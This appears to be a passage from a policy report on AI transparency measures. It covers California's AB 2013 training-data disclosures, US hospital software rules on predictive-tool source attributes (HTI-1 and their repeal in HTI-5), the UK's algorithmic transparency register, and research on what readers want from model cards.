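In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products were mislabelled for vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random testing. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. Consumers cannot sue under federal law, so competitors do much of the policing. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued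 Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice while federal officials were investigating POM's own health claims.

Shen and colleagues call this the enforcement gap. It is likely to be wider for AI than for food, because nobody can work out from a finished model how many tokens its developer used or whether people consented to the use of their data, whereas a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice. California has few officials with the expertise to investigate, and critics called the state's earlier unstandardised privacy disclosures "functionally useless". Shen and colleagues want transparency laws to name one responsible agency, fund it adequately and set penalties in proportion to the violation.

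The vitamin figure is more than 30 years old and covers only two nutrients, so it doesn't show that half of all label information was wrong. It exists only because the agency did some testing, and nobody has a comparable figure for training-data disclosures. Shen and colleagues also mention signs of stricter enforcement in Mexico, so weak enforcement isn't inevitable.

Comparisons between AB 2013 and food labels tend to hide the fact that food manufacturers must use a standard format, which lets anyone compare the sugar in two cereals. AB 2013 sets no template, so a Californian who wants to compare OpenAI's training data with Anthropic's finds "trillions of tokens" in one company's disclosure and "billions" in the other's.

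Even an accurate label can have perverse effects. After the US required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a manufacturer is less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. AI developers can use "may include" similarly, applying it to copyrighted works, personal information and consumer data without finding out which of them they have.

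### What a list of contents leaves out

Shen and colleagues' third problem, the impact gap, would remain even if disclosures were detailed and true. Readers have to understand the disclosures, but in US federal home lending, 50 different forms overwhelm borrowers and haven't curbed predatory loans. Readers also need an alternative, but most large language models are trained on as much of the internet as their developers can collect. And customers' choices have to put enough pressure on companies to make them change their practices. The researchers therefore think disclosures should mainly serve journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to others.

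Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete inventory wouldn't make companies accountable, because it shows what is in a dataset but not why. For instance, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but the public doesn't know how the crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that the rules for these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions. Someone whose community is missing from the data could challenge such a rule only if they knew about it. Orr adds that documentation often presents a series of improvised decisions as a tidy story, so readers don't realise the developers could have chosen differently.

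AB 2013 does require developers to give reasons on two points: how the data serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or changed the data. OpenAI answered the first with a sentence about creativity, science and daily life. Orr is right that this reveals none of the choices, but OpenAI is at least partly at fault, since a serious reply could have explained why it weighted some sources more heavily than others.

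Defenders of the law reply that a rough summary is a starting point. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the AI policy non-profit CAIDP, calls transparency "often the first step toward accountability". According to Popular AI, a summary may give an illustrator a source and a range of dates to investigate. Legislators can already learn from the disclosures that OpenAI trains on material from its users and that Google's datasets include personal or consumer information. They don't need a list of works to decide whether to regulate either practice.

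Litigants can compare a company's public account with the documents it has to produce in court, much as Johnston compared Anthropic's disclosure with the evidence about pirated books. This works best when the company has made a definite statement. If it has written only that its data "may include" copyrighted material, a court document showing that the data does include such material won't contradict the disclosure.

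## US hospital software: giving clinicians facts about predictive tools

A US federal rule covers the sepsis tool, though California's law doesn't. Since January 2025, the rule has required companies that sell certified health-record software, which hospital staff use to read charts and see alerts, to provide 31 facts about every predictive tool they supply with that software. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

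The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that sets the criteria for certifying such software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so vendors have a strong reason to seek it.

### Thirty-one facts about each tool

The office published the HTI-1 rule on 9 January 2024, and it took effect on 8 February. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024) defines a predictive tool as any technology that supports decisions using a model that derived relationships from training data. In a guide for vendors, ONC (2024) explains that this includes both simple risk calculators and language models that draft clinical notes, however low the stakes. It excludes body mass index because the formula does not come from training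 data. Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to give customers the updated software, and from 1 January 2025 they had to keep the facts current.

The office calls these facts source attributes. The table shows eight of them, with invented uses by the rural hospital that is considering the sepsis tool:

| Source attribute | Can the vendor mark it unavailable? | What the hospital could do with it |
|---|---|---|
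| Intended patients | No | Keep the tool switched off on the children's ward if it is for adults |
| Who paid for the tool's development | No | Look harder at the test results if the funder profits from more alerts |
| Which records the developer included in or excluded from training | No | Find out that none came from a rural hospital |
| How relevant the training data are to the place of use | No | Ask for a trial before buying |
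| How often somebody monitors the tool's accuracy | No | Plan its own checks in between |
| Who tested the tool on outside data | Yes | Give less weight to a test by the developer |
| Accuracy on outside data | Yes | Estimate how many cases the tool would miss |
| Accuracy on the hospital's own data | Yes | Decide whether to keep using the tool |

Vendors may mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable. Nine of these concern tests on outside or local data, or the tool's effect on patients' health. The other two concern how often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance. The rural buyer needs the results of those tests more than almost anything else on the list, because a tool can do well on more records from the same two city hospitals but badly on her patients.

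The office could not reasonably require the results of tests that nobody had run, and the software must at least show that the information is missing. But a buyer who sees "not available" can't tell whether nobody tested the tool or the developer withheld the results from the vendor.

Some of the other attributes have exceptions too. Hospitals still use risk formulas from old research papers, and a vendor that supplies one is allowed to state that details of the original patients are unavailable and can't be recreated. If a language model reads only free text, the vendor can state that the model's training data didn't include variables such as race or preferred language. This could mislead the sepsis company's customers, because nurses often record these details in their notes even when the data have no separate column for them.

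A fixed list of questions also didn't guarantee comparable answers. The office didn't specify which measures of accuracy or fairness vendors should report, and it set no minimum scores or display format. If one vendor reported the share of sepsis cases its tool caught and another reported the share of its alerts that were correct, a buyer couldn't rank the tools from those two figures.

Vendors were checked only lightly. They attested that they met the requirements, and in May 2024 the office's guide stated that there was no test procedure. Vendors also had to manage eight kinds of risk, including risks to safety, fairness and privacy, and publish a summary of how they did so. The organisations that certify the software had to review this summary, but vendors decided how much detail to give. The summary was the only part of the scheme written for the public, who could read it online, while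 the attributes themselves were inside the hospital's software.

### From the developer to the bedside

The company that built the sepsis tool knows where its training records came from, but HTI-1 puts the duty to disclose on the vendor of the record software. If the vendor supplies the tool as part of its own product, it has to provide the attributes. The vendor can require the company to hand over the facts as a condition of the deal.

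If the hospital instead buys the tool directly from the sepsis company and connects it to its record software, the record software's vendor must still provide fields for the 31 attributes but doesn't have to fill them in. This applies even if the tool runs on data from the vendor's software and its alerts appear there. The sepsis company has no duty under HTI-1 because it doesn't sell certified software. If it supplies no information, the fields stay empty unless the hospital's staff find the answers and type them in.

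The same tool could therefore come with a full set of facts or none, depending on who sold it. The rule may also have discouraged vendors from including other companies' tools in their products, since doing so made them responsible for the facts about those tools.

Someone at the hospital then has to judge the facts, and at the rural hospital that may be only the buyer. HTI-1 at least allowed hospital staff to correct the attributes and add new ones. In an example from the office's guide, a hospital retests a tool after three months of use and records the result, which the vendor doesn't know about.

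Few of the other formats let a deployer update the document in this way, and a local test result is probably the most useful fact the document can contain. Other hospitals may never see that result, though. A vendor that learns of such a test must add the result to its own description, but the certification rules apply to vendors and don't require hospitals to report anything.

A nurse who sees an alert has seconds to decide whether to believe it, and she won't learn much about the patient in front of her from 31 facts about the tool in general. She may not even be able to open them, because HTI-1 requires access only for "a limited set of identified users". The hospital chooses these users, and they could be mostly administrators.

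Facts about a predictive tool would help a nurse more if somebody read them beforehand and turned them into an instruction. For example, if the developer had excluded dialysis patients from the training data, the hospital could tell nurses to ignore a low score for those patients and use their own judgement.

### Why the office dropped the requirement

In December 2025, under a new administration, the office proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. One of the revisions would delete the source attributes for predictive tools, which the office now called "model cards", along with the duty to manage the tools' risks. The law firm reports that the office proposed this because nobody had demonstrated that the cards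 were useful in care and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. The office had "significantly scaled back its approach", as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The rule removed only 14 criteria and left 39 intact, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But it still deleted the model cards and the risk-management duty.

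Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the decision, sets out the office's final reasons. The office said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care.

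The first reason is plausible, given how little time clinicians have, but clinicians' use is a poor test of whether the cards were useful. A large majority of the public comments on the proposal opposed removing them, and some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools, govern their use and oversee safety. A buyer might open a card once, before signing a contract that affects thousands of patients, and a count of how often clinicians open it at the bedside would miss that. Low use by clinicians would be even less surprising if hospitals had limited access to a few administrators, as HTI-1 allowed.

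The commenters' argument is also weak, because they showed who could have used the cards but not how many hospital committees read them or rejected a tool because of them. Such figures would be better evidence than either side's account of the typical reader. The requirement also had less than a year to have an effect before the office proposed to end it, and many hospitals choose their software years in advance.

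The argument about cost is hard to assess because the department's estimate of the savings from HTI-5 covers every change in the rule, and doesn't show how much vendors will save by dropping the cards. The estimate is $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year forever. The office acknowledged in 2024 that the requirements for predictive tools were among the two most expensive parts of HTI-1 for vendors.

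ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that cutting requirements in general will help new companies enter the market and give hospitals more choice. Its 2024 analysis partly weakens that argument for model cards. ONC expected vendors that supplied no predictive tools to face little or no cost for the attributes, and noted that many of these vendors were small. The burden would therefore have fallen mainly on companies that already supplied such tools. It could still have deterred a small vendor from starting to offer them, which may be what ONC means by discouraging investment.

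The third reason leaves a gap. According to Nonalgorithmic, many of the decision-support tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review, so only the rule against discrimination applies to them. A sepsis tool that missed half the cases in every group of patients would be dangerous, but it probably wouldn't be discriminatory.

Vendors were happier than most commenters. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health-record software companies, was "pleased to see" that the office had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement doesn't mention model cards, so it isn't evidence that vendors found them especially burdensome or wanted to hide anything.

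### What hospitals can still ask for

From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requiring them again with every model update. This could work better than the federal HTI-1 rule in one respect, because a hospital that buys the sepsis tool directly can require the company that has the facts to provide them. The hospital can also ask for a specific measure of accuracy, which the rule never required.

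But contract terms depend on bargaining power. A chain of 40 hospitals can refuse to buy a tool without a complete card, and its lawyers can write the clause once and reuse it. The rural hospital may have to accept the company's standard terms. Under HTI-1, both got the same facts about the tools that came with their record software, without having to negotiate.

The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, offers a voluntary alternative. Its model card includes much of the same information as the source attributes, such as a tool's intended use, known risks and training data. In its 2024 guide, the office had described the attributes as a baseline on which groups of public and private organisations could build their own model cards.

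A tool's developer can complete the coalition's card however the tool is sold, so the card could cover the sepsis tool even when the record vendor has no part in the sale. But the coalition can't compel developers to fill it in. On Hugging Face, where cards are also voluntary, most publishers left out their models' limitations. Hospitals have more influence over a supplier than people who download a free model do, but only if enough hospitals insist on the card. If they do, a shared format would spare developers from answering a different questionnaire for every customer.

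Even a complete card can't replace watching how a tool performs. HTI-5 also ends the requirement for vendors to manage the risks of the tools they supply, so a hospital that wants continuing checks will have to run them itself or pay someone else to. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record which alerts their staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes.

HTI-1 had required software to support part of such a record, but only for tools based on fixed rules from medical guidelines or research. Vendors had to let clinicians give feedback on these tools, and let hospitals export that feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the place. HTI-1 set no equivalent requirement for predictive tools, although their errors are usually harder to foresee.

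A record like this can show how often clinicians approve requests that an AI did not. In a Medicare pilot in six states, AI companies help decide in advance whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Some of this may be intentional, since a cautious system would pass every doubtful case to a person. But the companies are also paid partly from the savings when Medicare refuses a request, which gives them a reason to set the system to approve too few.

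The source attribute on funding might not have revealed that incentive, because it covers who paid for a tool's development, not how its owner makes money. The public learned of problems in the pilot only because officials had kept records and a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to get them. The records showed that in the first three months Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies, over matters such as late decisions and apparently wrong refusals.

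## The UK's public register of government algorithms

British government departments are supposed to describe the algorithms they use without waiting for a request or a lawsuit. They fill in a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) and publish it in a single register on GOV.UK. The body that uses a tool (its deployer) writes the record, as a hospital would for the sepsis tool.

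### One form in two tiers

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. Tier 1, for the general public, gives the tool's name, a short description, a web link and a contact address. Tier 2, for specialists, has dozens of fields on who is responsible for the tool, how staff use it, how the model works, which data it uses and how people can appeal. Officials launched the standard in November 2021, tried it out with public bodies and revised it several times.

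The standard was voluntary until 6 February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for all departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published ten months later, sets out the order in which organisations must comply. Sixteen ministerial departments and the tax authority, HMRC, had to comply first. The remaining departments come next, along with agencies that serve the public.

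Publishing records is voluntary for councils and police forces. In *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, its reply to a freedom of information request, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted only two records from police forces.

A tool that is in use or on trial needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or deals with the public directly. Whether it meets this test depends more on where it is used than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text needs a record when it reads application forms, because it might misread some applicants' writing, but not when it is used in an archive. Civil servants can use Microsoft Copilot to summarise their own meetings without a record, but a department needs one if it uses a language model to summarise the public's replies to a consultation.

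Departments may leave out anything they could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act, for example to protect national security, a supplier's trade secrets or a tool that people might try to game. Under the policy, they should give a less specific answer where they can, rather than no answer. A department should skip the record altogether only if the tool's existence is secret.

### What one record tells a citizen

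People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. It published a record of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in December 2025, 22 months after the standard became compulsory.

Tier 1 gives a claimant very little information. It explains what an advance is and states that the model is "a supervised machine learning classifier", which few claimants will understand. The contact address field is empty.

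Tier 2 is more useful. When the model rates a request as high risk, an employee reviews it and decides whether to pay. The department mixes in some requests from a control group and doesn't tell the employee which requests the model flagged or how it scored them. This is sensible, because a reviewer who knew the score might simply follow it. If the employee approves a flagged request, the money typically arrives a day later than with automatic approval. Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way or apply again.

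DWP also reports that the model is about three times better at finding fraud than a random sample of requests. But it doesn't give the rate for the random sample, so a claimant can't work out how often the model flags people unnecessarily. If employees refuse 1% of randomly chosen requests, they would refuse about 3% of flagged ones, and the other 97% would have been flagged unnecessarily. If they refuse 20% of randomly chosen requests, they would refuse about 60% of flagged ones.

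Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* found that the algorithm's correct flags led to about 2,300 rejections a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of applications. To work out how often the algorithm is wrong, a reader would also need the number of flagged requests, which DWP doesn't give in the record.

DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. They include how often DWP uses the model and eight of the nine fields on the data used to develop it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a fraudster who knew what raised the score could change an application to keep it low. It's harder to see how anyone could exploit the model's version number, or the knowledge that the data consist of text or numbers. DWP also withheld the model's name, which is the title of the record.

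No outside supplier was involved, so commercial confidentiality can't explain the gaps. The gaps also do little to hide the system's scale. DWP states elsewhere in the record that it paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model profiled around a million people in a year.

The record is also more reassuring than the fairness assessment it links to. In that assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination but announced that it would retrain the model, partly to reduce inconsistencies in the disparities it had measured between groups. In the record, published five months later, DWP repeats the finding of minimal concerns but describes retraining only as routine maintenance. It doesn't mention its decision to retrain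 this model or say whether it had done so. A claimant would have to follow the link to the assessment to learn of the decision.

At least one watchdog has used the record. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who live in the UK under the Brexit agreements, had heard concerns that the model might discriminate by nationality. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) lists the record among the sources DWP pointed the IMA to. But the IMA learned from classified information, which DWP shared in meetings and on a site visit, that nationality is not a risk factor. An EU citizen who reads the record can't check this, so they have to trust the IMA.

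### From six records to at least 150

| Date | Records in the register |
|---|---|
| About May 2024 | 6 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | Over 70 |
| November 2025 | "Over 36" |
| 2026 | At least 150 |

The first figure follows from Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which reported 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That leaves about six from the standard's first two and a half years. The figure of 33 comes from the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

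Two ministers gave different counts of the register's records in written answers, which appear in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Feryal Clark reported over 70 in July, but four months later Ian Murray reported "over 36", which was probably out of date.

The last figure comes from the UK government's register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*. The register shows 50 records per page and its third page is full, so it contains at least 150 records.

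The register has grown, but counting its records gives very different tools equal weight. It includes a model that estimates how violent a prisoner may be and another that sorts visitor visa applications by likely complexity. It also includes two mortgage calculators, the search engine on GOV.UK and a tool that detects unauthorised uses of HMRC's logo. Some of the chatbots are only for staff, so departments may not have had to record them. A department that recorded ten calculators could look more open than one that recorded a single fraud model.

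It is hard to say how many records the register should have. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, surveyed 87 government bodies for a report published in March 2024. It found that 37%, or about 32, had deployed AI and that 70% were piloting or planning it. The register had only about six records at the time, some probably from councils and police forces, so it was missing many of the bodies that used AI. But the survey counted organisations rather than tools, and some of their AI would have been outside the register's scope.

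The Government Digital Service, which now runs the standard, asked each organisation to list all its tools that need a record. Together, these lists would show how many such tools there are, but the service's May 2025 progress report didn't give a total. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, Murray only described the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

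### Why records were slow to appear

Officials expected from the start that scope would be a problem. Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021), a post on an official blog, called deciding which tools to include a "prominent challenge". The government still made the standard compulsory ten months before it published the policy on which tools were covered. The policy helps a lot, but departments must still judge what counts as a "significant influence". For example, a caseworker who reads an AI summary before deciding a claim may or may not think it influenced her.

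Each record also needs several people's agreement. The team that runs the tool writes a draft, someone must check the answers against the exemptions in freedom of information law, and any supplier may want to protect its secrets. In November 2024, nine months after the standard became compulsory, Clark told Parliament that departments had been drafting their records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This fits the explanation that the people writing records lack time, although none of the official accounts gives figures for how long drafting or approval takes.

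Under the policy, companies that sell tools for decisions about the public should accept this level of openness, and departments should make that clear when they invite bids. Suppliers can cooperate, as Imosphere did when it worked with Dorset Council to write the council's record on a tool for setting social care budgets. But a department that didn't mention transparency when it signed a contract has less power to insist on it afterwards.

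Departments also face little pressure to publish. The main pressure comes from the approval process for large or risky digital spending, in which a department must explain how it is meeting the commitment to publish. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" will "not lead to an automatic rejection", though the department must then explain why it can't comply. Having to explain may embarrass a department that wants money for a new system, but the process doesn't apply to old systems that need no new funding. When a member of the House of Lords asked about a legal duty in 2023, the government replied that the standard was still evolving, according to Parallel Parliament.

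Few citizens seem likely to ask for a missing record either. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes openness in government, reports that people in the public research behind the standard liked the idea of published records but might not look for them. They wanted specialists to scrutinise the records on their behalf. The two tiers reflect this, but they work only if specialists read the records and can learn enough from Tier 2, which the IMA could not do.

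Officials have accepted much of the criticism. Computer Weekly reported that DSIT's top official, Sarah Munby, told the committee's hearing in January 2025 that "there's more to do on transparency". The department agreed that it should publish more records and correctly said that the pace was increasing.

In May 2025 the Government Digital Service introduced a fourth version of the form, with clearer prompts meant to reduce redrafts. The new form separates the data used to build a model from the data the tool processes in daily use, and works better for bought-in tools and language models. The service also planned to study whether existing records achieve their purpose. None of these changes added a penalty or an outside check on whether the records are complete.

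### What a missing record means

The Netherlands opened a similar register in December 2022, after a scandal in which its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The Dutch at least have a figure for what is missing from their register, because in 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government bodies directly about their AI systems instead of relying on what they had published. It counted 433 systems, including experiments. Only about 5% were in the register, though some of the others may not have belonged there.

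A study in New York City shows how little outsiders can learn without such a survey. The city has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under this law, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or staff must have the tools audited for bias every year and post a summary online. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports.

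The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the 95% of employers without a report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, may use one but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters rely on it too little for the law to apply, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which from the employer's website. The share of covered employers that had posted a report could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if the law applied to all 391, to 100%, if it applied only to the 18 that posted one.

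Readers of the British register also can't tell why a record is missing, although its central site makes records easier to find than the EU's training-data summaries. In June 2026, the organisation filter on the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* listed 16 of the 17 bodies that had to comply first, but not the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. The department may have no tool in scope, it may be late, or the filter may be incomplete.

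Departments have already been asked to decide which of their tools need a full record. Without writing any more of these records, they could publish a line for each tool they considered, with its name, the decision and the reason. Readers could then usually tell whether a missing record was overdue or not required, and could challenge decisions that looked wrong.

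## What readers want from transparency documents: a survey of users, builders and policymakers

Designers of transparency documents have often had to guess what readers want. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people in 27 countries between October 2025 and April 2026 about the generative AI tools they used.

The survey covered 250 end users, who work with tools such as chatbots; 94 builders, who develop AI or products that contain it; and 56 policymakers, who work on AI regulation or advise on it. The sepsis company's engineer would count as a builder and the regulator as a policymaker. The patient doesn't fit any of the groups, because other people operate the tool that affects him.

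### How the survey measured a gap

Participants rated the importance of 13 features from 1 to 5. Six were things people might see while using a tool, such as its sources, a plain-language explanation, or a confidence score for an answer. The other seven concerned how companies govern their tools, and included independent audits, information about training data, and public documentation such as model cards and system cards. Participants also answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether each feature was available in a tool they had used recently or regularly.

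The researchers calculated a gap score for each feature by converting its average importance rating to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracting the percentage of people who said the feature was available. That percentage leaves out people who didn't know. For privacy information, end users' ratings average about 91 on this scale and 66% said their tool provided it, so the gap is 25 points. Builders' ratings average about 87 and 80% said they had it, so their gap is 7 points.

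The score is crude because it subtracts the share of people who have a feature from a rating of how important it is. If everyone rated a feature four out of five and three-quarters of them had it, the gap would be zero, even though the other quarter lacked something they considered important.

Leaving out the "don't know" answers probably makes the survey understate these gaps, especially for documents, since a document is of no use to someone who doesn't know whether it exists. Of the 400 participants, 121 couldn't say whether independent audits were available and 97 couldn't say whether documentation was, compared with at most 35 for any feature they might see while using a tool.

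### Similar wishes, unequal access

| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the 13 features, out of 100 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who said a feature was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Knew of or had used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

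Users, builders and policymakers largely agree on what transparency is for, which complicates the explanation that documents fail because readers need different things. When asked what mattered most in using AI, all three groups put accuracy and privacy first, and all three had privacy among their top two goals for transparency. They differed somewhat in emphasis, with end users rating sources higher than the others did and policymakers giving more weight to audits and training data.

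The groups differ much more in what reaches them. The average gap was 35 points for end users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders, almost entirely because of differences in availability.

Smith and colleagues see this as a sign of builders' power, since builders have the most influence over which features and documents exist. The survey can't test that claim because it recorded what people thought their tools offered, not how those features came about. Builders may also know where to look, which is the explanation the researchers favour for privacy information, since it is usually in policies and settings menus. Or builders may use different tools than the other groups.

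Fewer than a third of end users had heard of model cards, so rewriting the cards in plainer language would help few of them unless somebody also showed them the cards. Even the end users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

Confidence scores were among the features that were scarce for all three groups, with a gap of 55 points for end users and about 30 for the other two. A model card can report how often a tool is right on average, but no document written before release can give a nurse the sepsis tool's confidence score for a particular patient.

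### How the situation changes what people choose

The survey also asked people to pick the three features they would find most useful in particular situations. Everyone imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is. In a second scenario, which differed by group, end users asked about a headache that had lasted four hours, policymakers asked about transparency standards for a briefing, and builders chose a model for a customer service chatbot.

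| Feature | North pole (everyone) | Headache (end users) | Briefing (policymakers) | Choosing a model (builders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 64% | 74% | 73% | 43% |
| Plain-language explanation | 74% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| Confidence score | 48% | 39% | 45% | 48% |
| Limits on what to use the tool for | 14% | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Training data | 20% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Public documentation | 6% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

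In the north pole scenario, 12% of end users chose limits on use, but 44% of the same people did so when they imagined asking about their health. The share of builders who picked at least one feature about governance also rose, from 56% to 77%, when they had to choose between models.

Policymakers' choices changed less, possibly because they were still judging a chatbot's answer. They were never asked to imagine deciding whether a company had broken a rule, which is when a regulator would most need the company's documents.

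Few people in any group chose public documentation, even when picking a model. This is partly because the survey listed limits, training data and test results separately, although a good model card contains all three. But the result still suggests that people want particular facts more than a document. For example, a warning that nobody has tested a sepsis tool outside city teaching hospitals should be easy to find without reading the whole card.

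The researchers also held an online focus group with end users from the survey. Participants discussed invented cases, including one in which a chatbot attributed a woman's chest pain to stress or indigestion when she was having a heart attack. They again asked for sources, everyday explanations and confidence scores, and in the medical case they also wanted clear limits. They also worried about where their own data went, and one asked who was going to hold the companies responsible.

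### Who took part

The policymakers are the weakest part of the sample because the researchers found them mainly through their own contacts and those contacts' acquaintances. Officials who know researchers in this field are more likely than others to have heard of model cards, so the 70% awareness figure is probably too high for policymakers in general. These respondents may also be better at finding what companies publish, which would make them more satisfied with current practice.

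The group is also small. The 49% who said current practice reflects their needs very well are about 27 people. Even in a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the survey can't show whether policymakers are better or worse served than builders. The larger difference between end users and policymakers is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could partly reflect how the researchers recruited each group.

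The paper gives conflicting accounts of how most of the builders joined. According to the main text, they came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, but according to the appendix, they came through the researchers' professional networks. If the appendix is right, the builders may also be unusually well informed.

About two-thirds of participants lived in the United States or South Africa, and only 12 people came from the poorer countries in the sample. Everyone spoke English, and nearly 60% used generative AI every day. The survey therefore reveals little about people who avoid AI, or who don't know that a hospital or employer is using it on them.

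### What people do with an answer

People who say they want sources don't always ask for them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 exchanges in which someone replied to a chatbot's claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the person asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the person didn't visibly question the answer, though some may have checked it elsewhere.

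The chatbots' answers were also difficult to check. Almost 32% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The conversations end in October 2025 and the saved copies may have lost some links, so people using current tools probably see more links.

### Experiments with documents

A few experiments have tested whether documents change what readers notice. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers an invented assignment from a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to use face recognition to identify repeat thieves and detect suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs, mostly of people who appeared to be white men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Boyd published the experiment as a journal article in 2021.

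The engineers spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud as they planned the project. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. One engineer skimmed the datasheet, repeatedly saying "don't care", until reaching the statement that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them. The engineer then said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". All four engineers who suggested replacing the dataset had a datasheet.

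With groups this small, the difference between seven and four could easily be chance. The datasheet was also unusually frank in stating that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male. A datasheet that listed no known biases might have reassured the engineers instead.

Readers can only act on a document if they understand it. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed a standard Hugging Face card to 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. Almost half couldn't work out from the card that the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Part of the problem was that the model was a fine-tuned version of another, so the information was split between two cards.

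The analysts then tried an interactive card, which let them type in their own sentences and see how well the model handled text about different groups of people. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to understand. They always saw it second, after a demonstration, so practice may have helped. Many of its improvements, such as a short summary, plainer words and warnings, would also work on an ordinary card. The material on ethics was less successful. One analyst, reading about unintended uses, asked how anyone was supposed to know what was unintended.

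The largest and most recent of these experiments, reported in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), compared a short card with a longer report covering the same topics. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each participant read a card about one proposed AI system and a report about another, and after each wrote an email supporting or opposing that system. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates.

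All three groups finished faster with the card and wrote better emails. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails scored higher if they used specific information to argue for a clear recommendation, so the grades measure how well people used the document, not whether they reached the right decision.

A single card therefore helped both specialists and the public, although Google's Data Cards team had concluded that ordinary users need separate documents. The findings may differ because everyone in this experiment faced nearly the same decision. Together with the survey's scenarios, this suggests that a document should be designed around the decision its readers face more than around the type of reader.

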